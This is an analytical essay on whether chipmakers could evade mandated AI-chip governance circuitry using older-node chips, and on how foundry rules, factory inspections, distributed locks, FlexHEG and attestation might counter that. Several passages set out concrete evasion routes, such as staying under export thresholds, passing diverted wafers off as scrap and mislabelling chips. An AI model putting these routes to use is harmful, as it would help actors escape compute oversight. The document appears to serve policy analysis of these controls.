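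To replace B200s in this way, each old chip would need about a seventh of the B200's link speed, or 257 GB/s. The first TPU could send and receive data only through its host computer, over a connection that *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues) puts at 12.5 GB/s. Google's second TPU had links of 320 GB/s, so the required speed is achievable, but those links would take up die area and power that the first TPU used for other things.

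Inference is easier to divide. Xie and colleagues designed their specialised data centres for "many independent but similar jobs" rather than one tightly connected computation, a design that suits a service with many users. Each copy of a large model still has to run on several chips. Ma and Patterson note that these chips exchange small, frequent messages during decode, so the delay on each message matters more than bandwidth. Spreading one copy over dozens of slower chips adds delay to every token.

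Training on millions of chips would also make failures frequent. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose one about every four hours, and a cluster of 2.6 million would lose one about every minute. Training systems recover by restarting from a saved copy of their progress, and Jouppi warns that frequent restarts can become burdensome. The largest group of tightly linked TPUs in his slides has 8,960 chips.

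### Matching 10,000 current accelerators

In this example, the older chips must match a cluster of 10,000 Rubin processors, which would draw 25 MW based on Nvidia's figure of 40,000 processors for a 100 MW site. The replacements are TPU-class chips, each with a 300 mm² die and a 215-watt share of the server's power. A wafer holds about 197 such dies, which gives 167 working chips at an 85 per cent yield. A wafer costs $4,500, as in the earlier 28 nm example, and a mask set costs $1.5 million.

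The three kinds of work need different numbers of chips:

- **Prefill** depends on 8-bit arithmetic, so the number of chips is 10,000 × 17,500/92, or 1.9 million.
- **Decode** depends on memory bandwidth. With the first TPU's memory, matching Rubin would take 10,000 × 19,200/34, or 5.6 million chips.
- **Training** depends on 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. If a 28 nm training chip did a sixth of the TPU's rate, or about 15 trillion operations a second, the cluster would need 2.6 million. This assumes fast enough links between them.

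The total cost in the table includes $36 per chip for packaging, cooling, circuit boards and power supplies, a figure derived from Khazraee and colleagues' 28 nm server. It also assumes that a data centre costs $10 million per megawatt to build, a rough rule of thumb. It excludes memory chips and design work. Rubin's total uses the B300's US price of $69,000, which is probably too low for a newer processor.

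| | 10,000 Rubins | 28 nm, prefill | 28 nm, decode | 28 nm, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 1.9 million | 5.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Wafers | – | 11,400 | 33,800 | 15,600 |
| Cost of wafers | – | $51 million | $152 million | $70 million |
| Power | 25 MW | 410 MW | 1,220 MW | 560 MW |
| Total bill | $0.9 billion | $4.2 billion | $12.5 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Masks as share of wafers and masks | – | 2.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
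| Masks as share of total bill | – | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Even if the masks cost ten times as much, they would be less than half a per cent of any of these bills. Electricity would cost far more than the masks. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost about $250 million a year for the prefill cluster, compared with $15 million for the Rubins.

The power figures are high partly because Google put only four TPUs in each server, and the host computer used more than half the electricity. A maker could attach more chips to each host, but the prefill chips alone would still draw 143 MW, nearly six times what the entire Rubin site uses. A better design would shrink the decode column the most. With three LPDDR5 modules per chip, the 1.9 million prefill chips would have about 290,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 1.5 times as much as the 10,000 Rubins.

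### What this means for the break-even rule

The same method gives a rough value for d. The B200 is the best chip to compare, because the available prices are for the B300, a later version of it. Matching one B200's arithmetic takes 49 old chips, which together draw 8.7 kW more. If each extra watt costs $10 for the building and $2.45 for four years of electricity, the old chips add about $109,000 for power and $3,000 for hardware. The buyer saves the $69,000 price of the governed processor, so d is about $43,000.

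The building should outlast several generations of chips. If only a third of its cost were charged to this generation, d would be about −$15,000, and the old chips would be cheaper overall than the governed one, because a large part of Nvidia's price is profit. Matching the B200's memory bandwidth would take 226 of the first TPUs, because their memory is slow, and d would then be between $220,000 and $530,000.

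The premiums that Chinese buyers recently faced, about $225,000 to $363,000 a chip, fall mostly within that second range. Copying a chip would therefore be a doubtful substitute for smuggling one if the copy had poor memory, but could be attractive if it had good memory. For a location-reporting rule, the gain was much smaller, about $37,500 for each smuggled chip, so an old-node chip would be worthwhile only on favourable assumptions. None of these values of d includes the cost of writing software for the new chip.

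### Smaller clusters and lower limits

A violator may not need to match 10,000 Rubins. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. A 10 MW site could hold about 46,000 of the 28 nm training chips with their servers. The wafers for those chips would cost about $1.25 million, less than a mask set.

At full speed, which real training runs never reach, such a site would need about four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. If the maker cut the host computers' power to almost nothing, the site could fit 133,000 chips and finish in a year and a half. If the limit were 10^24 operations, the first site would reach it in about 16 days and the second in about 6.

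Proposed limits cover that whole range. The strict training caps in the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare run from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Chips from older nodes are therefore a serious threat to a low cap but a weak one to a high cap. A rule on inference could be even easier to break, because a few dozen old chips with enough memory could run a stolen or openly available model for a small group of users.

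### Stacked, analogue and optical chips

Several new kinds of chip could reduce d because they don't need fast transistors. The most promising for older nodes places memory directly on top of the processor. Hybrid bonding joins a memory die to a logic die with up to 110,000 copper connections per square millimetre. Data then travels a much shorter distance than from an HBM stack beside the chip.

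*A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) estimates that reading bonded memory takes 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77 to 83 per cent less than HBM. Moving data at the B200's full memory bandwidth would take roughly 47 watts with bonded memory, compared with 237 watts with HBM.

Older logic is a reasonable match for this memory because decode needs little arithmetic for each byte it reads. Stacked dies are harder to cool, and Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage as one remedy. The H²-LLM accelerator uses 40 nm logic, and a later design stacks two memory dies on 28 nm logic. Both are research proposals, and their results would not show what a factory could make in volume or how well it would work in a data centre.

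Chinese industry figures have made the boldest claim for stacking. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM Could Match* (2025) covers a proposal by Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, to bond 14 nm logic to 18 nm memory. He said the combination could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm processors. A Chinese outlet quoted him as saying it reached 120 trillion floating-point operations a second, at 2 trillion per watt, and that this beat Nvidia's A100, though Nvidia rates the A100 at up to 312 trillion operations a second.

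The claimed efficiency is more impressive than the claimed speed. The B200 does 2.25 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, so if Wei's figure uses the same format, his chip would come close to that. But TrendForce cites no independent measurement and does not give the number format. The 14 nm node is also newer than the mature nodes that the argument about cheap masks relies on, and a 14 nm mask set costs about $4 million to $6 million.

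According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Wei also suggested using the technology for a machine that performs 10^21 operations a second. Based on his figures, the machine would need about 8.3 million chips, which alone would draw about 500 MW.

Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have built products that put processors inside the memory die. Ma and Patterson doubt that this approach suits language models in data centres. Programmers have to cut a model into pieces that each fit in a memory bank of 32 to 64 MB and rarely need to communicate with each other, and logic made in a memory process is slow and power-hungry. They prefer separate memory and logic dies placed close together, which can work on pieces about a thousand times larger.

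Analogue in-memory chips go further and use the memory cells to do the arithmetic. Each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance G. When the chip applies an input as a voltage V, the cell passes a current of G × V, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. This gives the sum of many products without moving any weights, and it does not depend on the smallest transistors. The drawbacks are noise, conductances that drift, and the circuits needed to convert between analogue and digital signals. These are easier to tolerate in inference than in training, which constantly rewrites the weights.

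Photonic (optical) chips do similar calculations with light. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review published in August 2026, concluded that photonic and neuromorphic chips (which imitate networks of nerve cells) were "not yet production platforms" for the largest language models. It predicts that optics will be useful sooner for links between chips than for calculation. Faster links would still help the maker of an old-node variant, because a cluster of old-node chips has to move more data between chips than a modern cluster does.

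## Who would make the chip, and whether it would be found

Finally, the argument from cheap masks assumes that a foundry will make the ungoverned variant and that nobody will notice or punish it. At the leading edge only three companies could make the chip, and all three have a lot to lose. At 28 nm a maker could choose among foundries with factories in about eight countries, and the main US rule on what foundries must check does not cover that node. Whether anyone finds the chip, and whether finding it makes a difference, depends mostly on which government has power over the maker.

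### How many foundries could make it

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic chips (which compute, unlike memory chips) at 3 nm or 2 nm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI logic chips at around 90 per cent in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They add that most AI chips were made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

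A leading-edge variant would need other suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten name ASML as the only maker of EUV machines and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only makers of high-bandwidth memory. They say no other company matches TSMC's scale in the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. A secret order would therefore have to get past several large companies that regulators already watch.

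The situation at older nodes is very different.

| Node | Foundries that can make it | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 2 nm | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| 7 nm and 5 nm | The same three, and SMIC | The same, and China |
| 16/14 nm | The same four, GlobalFoundries and UMC | The same |
| 28 nm | TSMC, UMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, SMIC, Hua Hong, STMicroelectronics | The same, and Switzerland |
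| Older than 28 nm | Most of these and dozens of smaller firms | Many, including Israel, Japan and Germany |

The 28 nm foundries have factories in Taiwan, China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Germany, France and the United States. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 7 nm chips since about 2022 without EUV machines, so the United States and its partners do not control all production even at the more advanced nodes.

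In 2022 Taiwan had about 70 per cent of the world's capacity for logic below 10 nm, and South Korea had nearly all the rest. New factories in the United States have since reduced both shares. China has roughly a third of the world's capacity at 28 nm and older, and its share is growing. By the end of 2025 SMIC could process more than a million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month across all its nodes, which is about 450,000 of the 12-inch size. UMC could process a little over 400,000.

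An order for ungoverned chips could take up a small share of a factory's output. The 46,000 training chips that would fit in a 10 MW site need about 280 wafers, or 0.7 per cent of the 40,000 that a 28 nm factory of ordinary size makes in a month. Matching 10,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors for training would take 15,600 wafers, or about 3 per cent of the factory's output for a year, and foundries regularly take on customers of this size.

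### What a foundry has to check

The United States already makes foundries check some orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set up a legal presumption about exported logic chips. It covers chips made at 16/14 nm or below, and any chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export one, the law presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip unless one of these conditions holds:

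- The government trusts the designer. BIS listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company. Designers based in Taiwan or an allied country, and not owned from China or another restricted country, also qualify if they give the foundry information that it reports to BIS every quarter.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and certifies that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
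- One of 24 approved packaging companies certifies the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS defines a die's approximate transistor count as its area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million, so a die reaches 30 billion at about 330 mm². Its first 16 nm process fits about 29 million, so a die would have to cover more than 1,000 mm², which is larger than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A single 16 nm die therefore always stays below 30 billion transistors, but a package with two large ones may not.

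BIS chose these tests because foundries can apply them. A foundry knows which node it is using, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. It may know little about what the chip does. Some contracts bar it from analysing the customer's design file, and BIS says performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer can also order a die just under a limit and have another company combine several dies in one package.

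For designers that BIS has not yet approved, the foundry also completes a vetting form, which requires it to ask whether the company is genuine and whether the company is on a government blacklist. Warning signs include a freight company as the final destination and a customer who seems to be overpaying, which someone ordering a few hundred wafers in secret might well offer to do.

The rule was still in force in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's summary, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS had stopped enforcing a companion rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, so the presumption now matters mainly for sales to China and other restricted destinations.

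Designers in allied countries were due to lose their automatic trusted status in April 2026 unless they had applied for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. After that, an applicant keeps the status for only 180 days. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for allied designers.

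A 28 nm chip falls outside the presumption, because 28 nm is an older node than 16/14 nm and its transistors are flat. The foundry still may not knowingly supply a blacklisted company, and a chip with enough computing power still needs a licence whatever its node. The main threshold is a score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. Google's first TPU scores 92 × 8 = 736, so a maker could package six such dies together and stay below the threshold.

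Even at newer nodes, the rule tests a chip's size and its customer's identity, and was not written to find missing governance circuitry. A variant with its licence check hardwired to "yes" would pass both tests. The rule is also most lenient towards approved designers such as Nvidia, which could make such a variant most cheaply.

The foundry receives a chip's complete layout before anyone makes the masks, so a regulator could require the foundry to confirm that the layout is identical to an approved one. That is much easier than working out what an unfamiliar design does, but each ordinary bug fix would need a new approval, and some companies now produce four or five chips a year. The June text of the Chip Security Act requires no such check.

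### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

A foundry can miss where its chips end up, as one known case shows. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US rules cut the Chinese company off. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. The die reportedly matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

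Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new foundry rule in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), together with sanctions on 16 companies, including Sophgo. BIS accused the companies of acting at Beijing's behest to advance China's chip production.

Press reports differed on whether TSMC learned of the match from TechInsights or had already noticed that a customer's chip resembled Huawei's. Either way, the dies had already left the factory. If Huawei obtained more than two million dies, as alleged, and a wafer yields about 60 of them, the orders came to about 33,000 wafers. TSMC ships around 13 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers a year, so the orders were only about a quarter of one per cent of its annual shipments.

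Since October 2023, US guidance had also told foundries such as TSMC to investigate any chip destined for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Bureau of Industry and Security officials later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the legal performance limits, and the guidance had not helped foundries identify those chips.

The case is strong evidence that a foundry can fail to stop production of a restricted chip for the wrong customer in time. It is weaker evidence about whether secret chips would be found. TechInsights could examine the Ascend 910B because Huawei sold products containing it. If someone kept every ungoverned chip in a private data centre, outside analysts would have nothing to take apart. A company that sold ungoverned variants to the public would run the same risk of discovery as Huawei.

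### Inspecting factories

Several proposals would send inspectors into the factories instead of relying on foundries to report their customers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspectors who would check which machines a factory has, estimate how many chips it can make, and take chips from the production line, perhaps half-finished, to see whether they contain the required circuitry. Inspectors could visit periodically or stay permanently. The nearest precedents are chemical weapons inspections, which combine a tour, physical checks and a review of the plant's records.

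Counting a factory's lithography machines gives an upper limit on its output. A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time makes about 115,000 exposures in a 30-day month. A 28 nm wafer needs about 50 exposures, one for each mask, so the machine can process about 2,300 wafers a month. A factory with 18 such machines could make at most about 41,000 wafers a month, or nearly seven million chips the size of those in the earlier cluster examples.

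That limit would expose a factory that claimed to make only half as much, but not a diversion of 280 wafers, which takes about 70 hours of one machine's time. Factory records might not reveal the diversion either, because even a well-run factory may scrap about 1 per cent of its wafers after breakage and processing faults, and the 280 wafers could be passed off as scrap.

An EUV machine shows that a factory can make the newest chips. Not having one is weaker evidence that a factory can't make advanced chips, because SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV.

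Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the whole chain, from making memory and logic dies, through testing and packaging, to assembling servers. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. They compare this monitoring with the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving them.

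They admit that chips are harder to inspect than missiles because it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does. But they say today's AI processors are easy to recognise by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their special circuits for matrix multiplication. An old-node copy could lack the high-bandwidth memory, which is the more visible sign. A 28 nm chip with ordinary phone memory would also need no EUV machine, so it could avoid two of the supply chain's tightest bottlenecks. Inspectors would have to examine the circuits to see what the chip was for.

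Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for hidden data centres. One of their approaches depends on each new chip leaving the factory with the correct mechanisms and enough protection against tampering. Until that technology is ready, they would have inspectors count chips in data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave.

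### How many chips to sample

The number of chips an inspector has to test depends on how rare the bad ones are. If a fraction f of the output lacks the circuitry, a randomly chosen chip is good with probability 1 − f, and n chips are all good with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad chip, the inspector needs (1 − f)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

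For small f, this is close to 3/f. The table gives the numbers for a perfect test and for one that detects only half of the bad chips it examines.

| Share of output without the circuitry | Samples needed, perfect test | Samples needed, test that misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.7% (280 wafers in a month's 40,000) | 427 | 855 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An inspector would need to test only a few hundred chips out of several million. The practical problems are how to choose and test them.

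The sample has to be random across everything the factory makes. Factories process wafers in batches, usually of 25, so the 280 wafers would be about 11 batches out of 1,600. An inspector who took all 427 chips from a handful of batches would probably miss those 11. Sampling only products labelled as AI processors would also fail if the maker had registered the variant as, say, a video chip.

An inspector who tested 100 chips a month would have about a 50 per cent chance of catching the 280 wafers in the month the factory made them, and no chance afterwards. If the maker placed the same order every month, the inspector would probably catch one of the orders within five months.

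The simplest test is to switch the chip on and request a signed message from it. That would catch a chip with no governance circuitry, but not one whose maker could use a factory setting to disable the circuitry after the inspection. Looking at the circuits directly is more reliable. Technicians remove the layers one at a time, photograph them and compare the pictures with an approved design. This destroys the chip and is slow for a modern processor, so testing hundreds would be expensive. The technicians would also need to know where to look, because a metal-only respin might change only a few wires.

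If the maker leaves the circuitry out by changing the upper wiring layers, inspecting a wafer before the factory adds those layers won't reveal the change, because the wafer will look exactly like a governed one.

A sample of any size gives inspectors no information about a production line they do not know exists. Wasil and colleagues list concealed manufacturing as the way to evade factory inspections. A maker with a secret line could put the required circuitry into every chip on its declared line and leave it out of chips made on the secret one.

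### Secret factories

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today, because they would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true for some years. They propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to its installation, forbidding by default any transfer of chips or chipmaking machines outside the agreement, and halting production wherever tracking is impossible. So few factories make these chips that, in the worst case, governments could halt all production.

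They expect secret factories to become feasible as an agreement's limit on computation falls. The limit would have to fall because better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less computation. Smaller computations need fewer or slower chips, which a simpler factory can make. Even 28 nm chips could be enough to exceed the lowest proposed limits.

Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres would defeat an agreement before hidden factories did, because a factory would always be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. A data centre with about 1,000 Nvidia H100 processors draws roughly 1 MW and uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

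Someone who can hide a data centre may not need a new factory. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips in the world, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could trace much of the remainder but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Chipmakers designed these chips before any mandate applied, so until the chips wear out, they are a cheaper source of ungoverned computing than any new variant without the circuitry.

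The case against secret factories is weakened because Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the size of a small 28 nm line, which might be no larger than the data centre it supplied. A line making 100 wafers a month could equip the 10 MW site in three months. At 50 exposures a wafer, it would need a lithography machine for about 25 hours a month, so one machine capable of 28 nm work would be enough. The line would still need dozens of other kinds of machine, very pure water and gases, and experienced engineers.

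A secret factory would cost far more than the masks. TSMC and its partners budgeted more than €10 billion for a factory in Dresden that will make 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm to 12 nm, or about €250 million for each 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. A much smaller line would cost more per wafer, because it would still need at least one of almost every machine. Even if a secret factory cost only €250 million, a $1.5 million mask set would be well under 1 per cent of the total, so the price of masks would not deter a maker who had to build one.

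A violator also doesn't need to build a secret factory if it can run a secret batch in a declared one, which takes the co-operation of a few managers. Random sampling is most effective against this kind of violation, but it would have to continue all year.

The concentration that makes tracking possible applies to the newest chips. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators, not ordinary processors or gaming GPUs. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain that already makes some notable AI chips.

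The strongest reply to these objections is that an agreement to track lithography machines and their spare parts could make a secret line much harder to build. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment for this reason. Only ASML and Nikon sell the 193 nm machines normally used for the finest layers at 28 nm, although Chinese companies are developing their own. Tracking these machines would be a large task, since foundries around the world already own many of them and sell used ones.

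### Whose law the maker is under

The break-even rule for leaving the circuitry out includes pL, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Both depend on where the chipmaker is and what its government wants.

To make a chip without the governance circuitry, a company bound by the law that imposes the mandate, such as Nvidia or TSMC's American subsidiary, would have to involve design engineers, a mask shop, a foundry, a packaging company and customers. Any of their employees could report it, perhaps for a reward, and the government could seize the company's assets or block its sales. As an example of the scale of recent penalties, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for exporting machines through South Korea without licences, according to Miller & Chevalier.

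These cases, including one in which Applied Materials' compliance staff used the wrong legal test, also suggest that a large chipmaker under US law is more likely to exploit a gap in a mandate than to defy it. For example, if a mandate covered only exports, a company could sell an ungoverned version at home, where a smuggler could buy it.

The United States can still reach many foreign companies outside the mandate's law because they use American technology. Under its foreign direct product rules, goods made abroad can need a US licence if the factory's main equipment was made using American technology or software. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million for sensors and software that two German subsidiaries had supplied to Huawei. Nearly every modern chip factory contains American equipment, so in principle a similar rule could cover ungoverned chips at any node,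 including 28 nm.

Design software is another point of control, since American companies and Siemens supply most of it, but export controls on it have failed before. Cadence, one of those companies, admitted selling software and hardware to a front for a Chinese military university, and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. The university had used another name, as someone copying a chip might.

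Rules of this kind are effective against companies that have something to lose in the United States. Bosch disclosed its own violations and co-operated. A small design firm with no American business could close and reopen under another name, so the foundry would be the better target. Diplomacy can also affect such rules. In 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, then suspended the change for about a year during trade talks with China.

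If a government orders or tolerates the variant, local inspectors and courts will not stop it, and employees who speak out will have little protection. Outsiders would depend on satellites, spies and analysis of imports. Wasil and colleagues suggest that satellites could look for the visual and thermal signs of chip factories as well as data centres. BIS bars companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from becoming approved designers, partly because they could face strong pressure to give foundries false information.

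Often there would be nothing to discover. SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei, which sells them openly, and no US mandate requires governance circuitry in them. For chips like these, L is close to zero, apart from any sanctions other countries impose, so p is irrelevant.

A treaty could change that only if the state joined it. Scher and colleagues propose access to chips as the incentive to join. Members could buy and make AI chips under inspection, but by default could not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Even between members, each transfer of equipment would need approval from the treaty's governing council, because a country could join, build up its factories and then withdraw. The council, led by the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. If either of those countries decided to make ungoverned chips, it could block the council's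 decisions, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and sanctions.

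## Designs and rules that make an ungoverned chip less useful

Even if masks are cheap, a government could write its mandate so that an ungoverned chip is worth less to its maker. Engineers have proposed two designs: small locks spread through the chip, and a monitoring processor beside it. Both mainly guard against people who have a finished governed chip, and neither stops a designer from leaving the circuitry out. A rule that data centres and model owners deal only with chips that can identify themselves would do more, because it lowers the value of an ungoverned chip even after it is made. But it would have little effect on a developer that doesn't rely on other companies' data centres or models.

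### Circuitry spread through the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI processor. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps a usage allowance that is zero when the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. If the signature matches a public key wired into the block, the allowance goes up by a set amount. Each operation uses one unit, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

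The chip stops when no new licence arrives, so nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a smuggled chip kept offline in an unknown place.

Each block needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or under 40,000 transistors, to check a signature, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, thinks 40,000 transistors is tight once engineers add protection against physical attacks. Even if each block needed three times as many, the total would be only 1.5 per cent of the chip's transistors.

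The number of blocks is the obstacle for the owner of a finished chip, who would have to defeat most of them without damaging the working logic beside them, and then repeat the job on every chip. Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design would still meet that goal if someone defeated the blocks on one chip at great expense.

A copier that reconstructs the circuit from the silicon would have to work out which parts do what, because the governance blocks are mixed in with useful logic. One that designs a new chip to match the original's published behaviour would never encounter the blocks. A copier working at 28 nm has to produce a new layout anyway, so it has less reason to start from the silicon.

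The blocks place no burden on a designer that never includes them, but they make a change of design after tape-out more expensive. Removing them would affect transistors all over the die, so the designer would probably need a full respin, at $44 million to $95 million for a 3 nm chip, instead of a metal-only respin at about $9 million. Over 100,000 chips, that is $440 to $950 each instead of about $90. Petrie recognises that governments may take part in designing and making chips, and recommends auditing the final design and examining a sample of the output. Those checks are a form of factory inspection, and would be needed whether the circuitry was in one place or in thousands.

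Effective locks would also give people a stronger motive to make ungoverned chips. Location reporting alone would cost a smuggler roughly $37,500 a chip on average. If every smuggled chip stopped working when its licence ran out, the smuggler would lose the chip's full value of $375,000, and a $100 million design for an ungoverned chip would pay for itself after about 270 chips instead of 2,700.

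### A separate guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small general-purpose processor between the chip and the outside world that can read everything going in and out. It could count the chip's operations and sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without giving the exact figure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the signing key and, optionally, permanently disables the AI chip.

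Unlike Petrie's blocks, a guarantee processor could check many kinds of rule, and its makers could update the rules after selling the chip. Guarantee processors could also exchange signed messages to verify claims about a training run spread over thousands of chips. For the owner of a governed chip, the protection is only as good as the enclosure. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think governments can probably compromise the best existing enclosures, but don't know what this would cost per device.

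Mask costs indicate how hard the mandate is to evade only if the guarantee processor is part of the AI chip's own die, because every die printed from that mask set then includes it. Petrie and Aarne point out that this also makes it harder to divert chips before the processor is attached. If the processor is a separate component, a manufacturer can use the same AI chip masks and produce an ungoverned chip by leaving the processor off.

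The safer arrangement would take longer to introduce than adding separate components to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the processor to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the changeover would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

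A company designing its own die can leave out the guarantee processor as easily as any other block. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list secretly making chips without the mechanism as one of the main threats. They propose registering and inspecting chips, data centres, factories and some chipmaking equipment in response. They acknowledge that no technical mechanism would stop a country with its own chip production from starting to make chips without the processor.

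FlexHEG makes omission less useful in one way, by letting governed chips shut out ungoverned ones. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure in which, before a job starts, each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to. It then encrypts the data so that only those chips can read it. A chip without a listed key cannot join, so the owner of ungoverned chips would need a whole cluster of them.

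### Attestation as a condition of access

Data centres, model owners and trading partners could all apply the same test, and companies already use versions of it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, notes that Google remotely checks that chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and that many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

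As a condition of access, attestation would have five steps:

1. The factory puts a unique private key into each chip, as Nvidia already does with the H100, according to Ansari.
2. The manufacturer or an overseer enters the matching public key in a registry of chips known to carry working governance circuitry.
3. As in a location check, whoever controls access sends the chip a new random number, so that a recording of an earlier reply is useless.
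4. The chip signs the number, along with a description of its firmware and the state of its governance circuitry.
5. The other party checks the signature against the registry and refuses access if it does not match or if the reported state breaks the rule.

Any ungoverned chip that a factory inspector misses goes into use. An attestation check, by contrast, rejects any chip that can't produce a valid signature, which requires a registered private key. A chip without such a key therefore fails even if nobody knows that an ungoverned variant exists.

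A chip's signature proves that it holds a registered key. It is evidence that the chip also has the governance circuitry only if someone checked for the circuitry before adding the key to the registry. If only the designer adds keys, everyone else has to trust the designer. For international use, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of keys, so that outsiders can compare them. Overseers would still have to monitor factories, but only those whose chips need to be registered, which is much easier than finding every factory that might be making ungoverned chips.

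Refusal adds a term to the break-even rule. If r is the value that an ungoverned chip loses because others will not deal with it, leaving the circuitry out pays when

F/V + d + pL + r < b

Unlike F/V, r does not shrink as the order grows, so refusal can deter large buyers for whom mask costs are negligible.

### Who would suffer from a refusal

A cloud customer has no chips of its own, so the company that runs the data centre makes the decision. Suppose an operator rents out an ungoverned processor at the B300's rate of about $63,000 a year, and customers who insist on attestation make up a fifth of the market. The operator loses nothing if others take the hours those customers would have rented. If the hours go unfilled, it loses about $50,000 over four years, fifty times the illustrative gain of $1,000 a chip from escaping a rule.

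Ansari rates refusal by cloud providers as possible today, since they already suspend accounts and limit access to chips. But customers can move to providers in countries with looser rules. A cloud rule therefore needs to cover most of the countries with large data centres, or the customers who most want to avoid governance will gather in the rest. Even then, it would not reach companies that run their own chips.

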